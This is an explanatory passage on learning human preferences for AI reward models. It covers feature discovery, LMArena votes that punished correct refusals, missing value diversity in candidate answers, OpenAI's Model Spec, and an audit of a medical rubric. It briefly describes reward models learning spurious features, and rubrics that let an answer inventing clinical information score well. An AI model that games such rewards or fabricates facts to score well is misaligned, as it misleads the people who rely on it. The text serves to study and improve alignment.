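Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur in a dataset its measurable preferences, and those that predict people's choices its expressed preferences. Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of an uninterpretable reward model's improvement over chance. Where people explained their choices, 60% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

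| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | +17% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

The method finds features that predict people's choices, but people may not endorse all of them. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, many of the refusals that voters disliked were correct responses to toxic requests. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest examples and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), with no loss on the other tests. The researchers chose to exclude a real preference, a decision they could not have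 derived from the data alone.

People probably rejected answers that emphasised sustainability because those answers digressed. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main cause, since three quarters of the people who supplied those choices placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The effect of digressing was probably attributed to "emphasises sustainability", as the effect of safety was attributed to speed in the earlier derivation of omitted-attribute bias. A reward model trained on these choices might then mark down a good answer about home insulation because it emphasises sustainability.

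Related methods have the same limitation. *Inverse Constitutional AI* looks for written principles that allow a language model to reconstruct people's choices. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) classifies features as positive or negative by their correlation with preferences. In *SparseRM* (2025), the features that best separated truthful from untruthful answers included one for false remarks, but also ones for summaries and joking. Joking may well help predict which answer is false, but few people would consider its absence a criterion for truthfulness.

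Some choices don't express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes answers from people who have no view and click to finish the task, answers from people who form a view on the spot, and answers caused by a faulty questionnaire. It recommends checks such as repeating or rewording questions before treating the answers as preferences. A discovered feature should go through the same approval as any other proposal, and the people approving it should read the examples behind its label.

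Feature discovery is also poor at detecting accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, partly because their representation of a text is unlikely to capture whether the text is correct.

### When the answers on offer are too similar

None of these methods can detect a preference about something that never differs between the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, a thousand comparisons will show which secular reply people like best, but not whether they would prefer one that draws on their faith.

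The researchers tested how common this is with 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests. Three of the answers were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. Nearly all the models' English answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

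Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by running a model several times with some randomness. Of the sets of four answers produced this way, only 15% on average contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. About 85% of such comparisons therefore could give a reward model no information about whether a person wanted a traditional answer. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

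To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. Standard training methods then learned all four kinds of preference better from these sets than from answers that 21 models had written independently.

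Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. Participants explained 44% of their choices, and developers can use these explanations as another source of candidate features. Movva and colleagues later compared Community Alignment with PRISM, an earlier dataset whose participants received the same instructions. The answers people chose between in PRISM differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content.

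The experiment shows that a dataset can hide even two of the best-known differences in people's values. The new answers may still miss other differences, because a model asked for diversity will supply the kinds it associates with the word. Before paying anyone to compare the answers, developers can run the first half of Movva and colleagues' method on them and add answers that vary in whatever is missing.

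### Who sets the top-level values

Besides using rubrics and comparisons, some developers publish the higher-level principles they want their models to follow. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

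OpenAI keeps the top level for itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. OpenAI has to answer for what its models do, and a customer who could rewrite the top level could remove the safety limits. Publishing the principles also lets outsiders see and dispute them, which they can't do with the weights inside a reward model. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape".

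In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version line by line with the previous one. He likes much of the document but criticises cuts such as the separate sections on "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI described the cuts as retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity is not a style. As in the dispute over lawns, one side sees a technical simplification where the other sees a value disappearing. Mowshowitz also notes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. In reward-learning terms, the Spec names the features but gives less guidance on their weights.

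In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using preferences as the target. They argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. People often construct preferences on the spot from richer values, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale, so there may be no complete ranking for a reward to represent. They also reject aligning AI with everyone's combined preferences. Instead, they propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

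Tutoring is a useful test of this argument. Students may choose the tutor who hands them the answers, but a good tutor makes them work. Data about their choices would then favor the worse tutor, while a criterion based on the tutor's role would not. The argument therefore supports written criteria over raw comparisons, but it doesn't support letting a single company write them. It also leaves a hard practical problem, because the more than one billion people affected by a popular chatbot disagree about its role.

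Public-input exercises so far have dealt with parts of this problem. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's, then trained a research model on the result. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study for the 2025 version of the Model Spec in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback. Later that year, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge model answers, compared their views with the Spec, and changed some passages. Participants could propose principles in the first exercise, while the later two mainly gathered reactions to OpenAI's draft or its models' answers. In all three, the company decided what to adopt.

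### Auditing the insulin rubric

An audit of the insulin rubric takes only a few minutes and finds several problems:

| Check | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Does each worry in the question have a criterion? | Needles do, but low blood sugar has only "safety monitoring" | Add "Explains how to recognise and treat low blood sugar", 7 points |
| Would two graders read each criterion the same way? | "Safety monitoring" could mean one sentence or a full schedule | State what to check and when |
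| How much weight is on things to avoid? | 10 of 32 points, or 31%, but nothing for padding or irrelevance | Add a penalty for material that doesn't help her decide |
| Can easy points hide a serious failure? | Yes, an answer that invents clinical information can score 0.64 | Cap the score of any such answer at 0.2 |
| Who could notice what is still missing? | Physicians may overlook daily life | Ask people who have started insulin to write their own lists first |

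With the first change alone, the positive points add up to 29. The answer that leaves out what to do when her blood sugar drops falls from 1.00 to 22/29 ≈ 0.76. The answer that includes this but leaves out the advice about doses rises from 0.82 to 25/29 ≈ 0.86 and overtakes it. The designers should then collect pairs of answers that score equally on the revised rubric and ask people with diabetes which they would rather have received.
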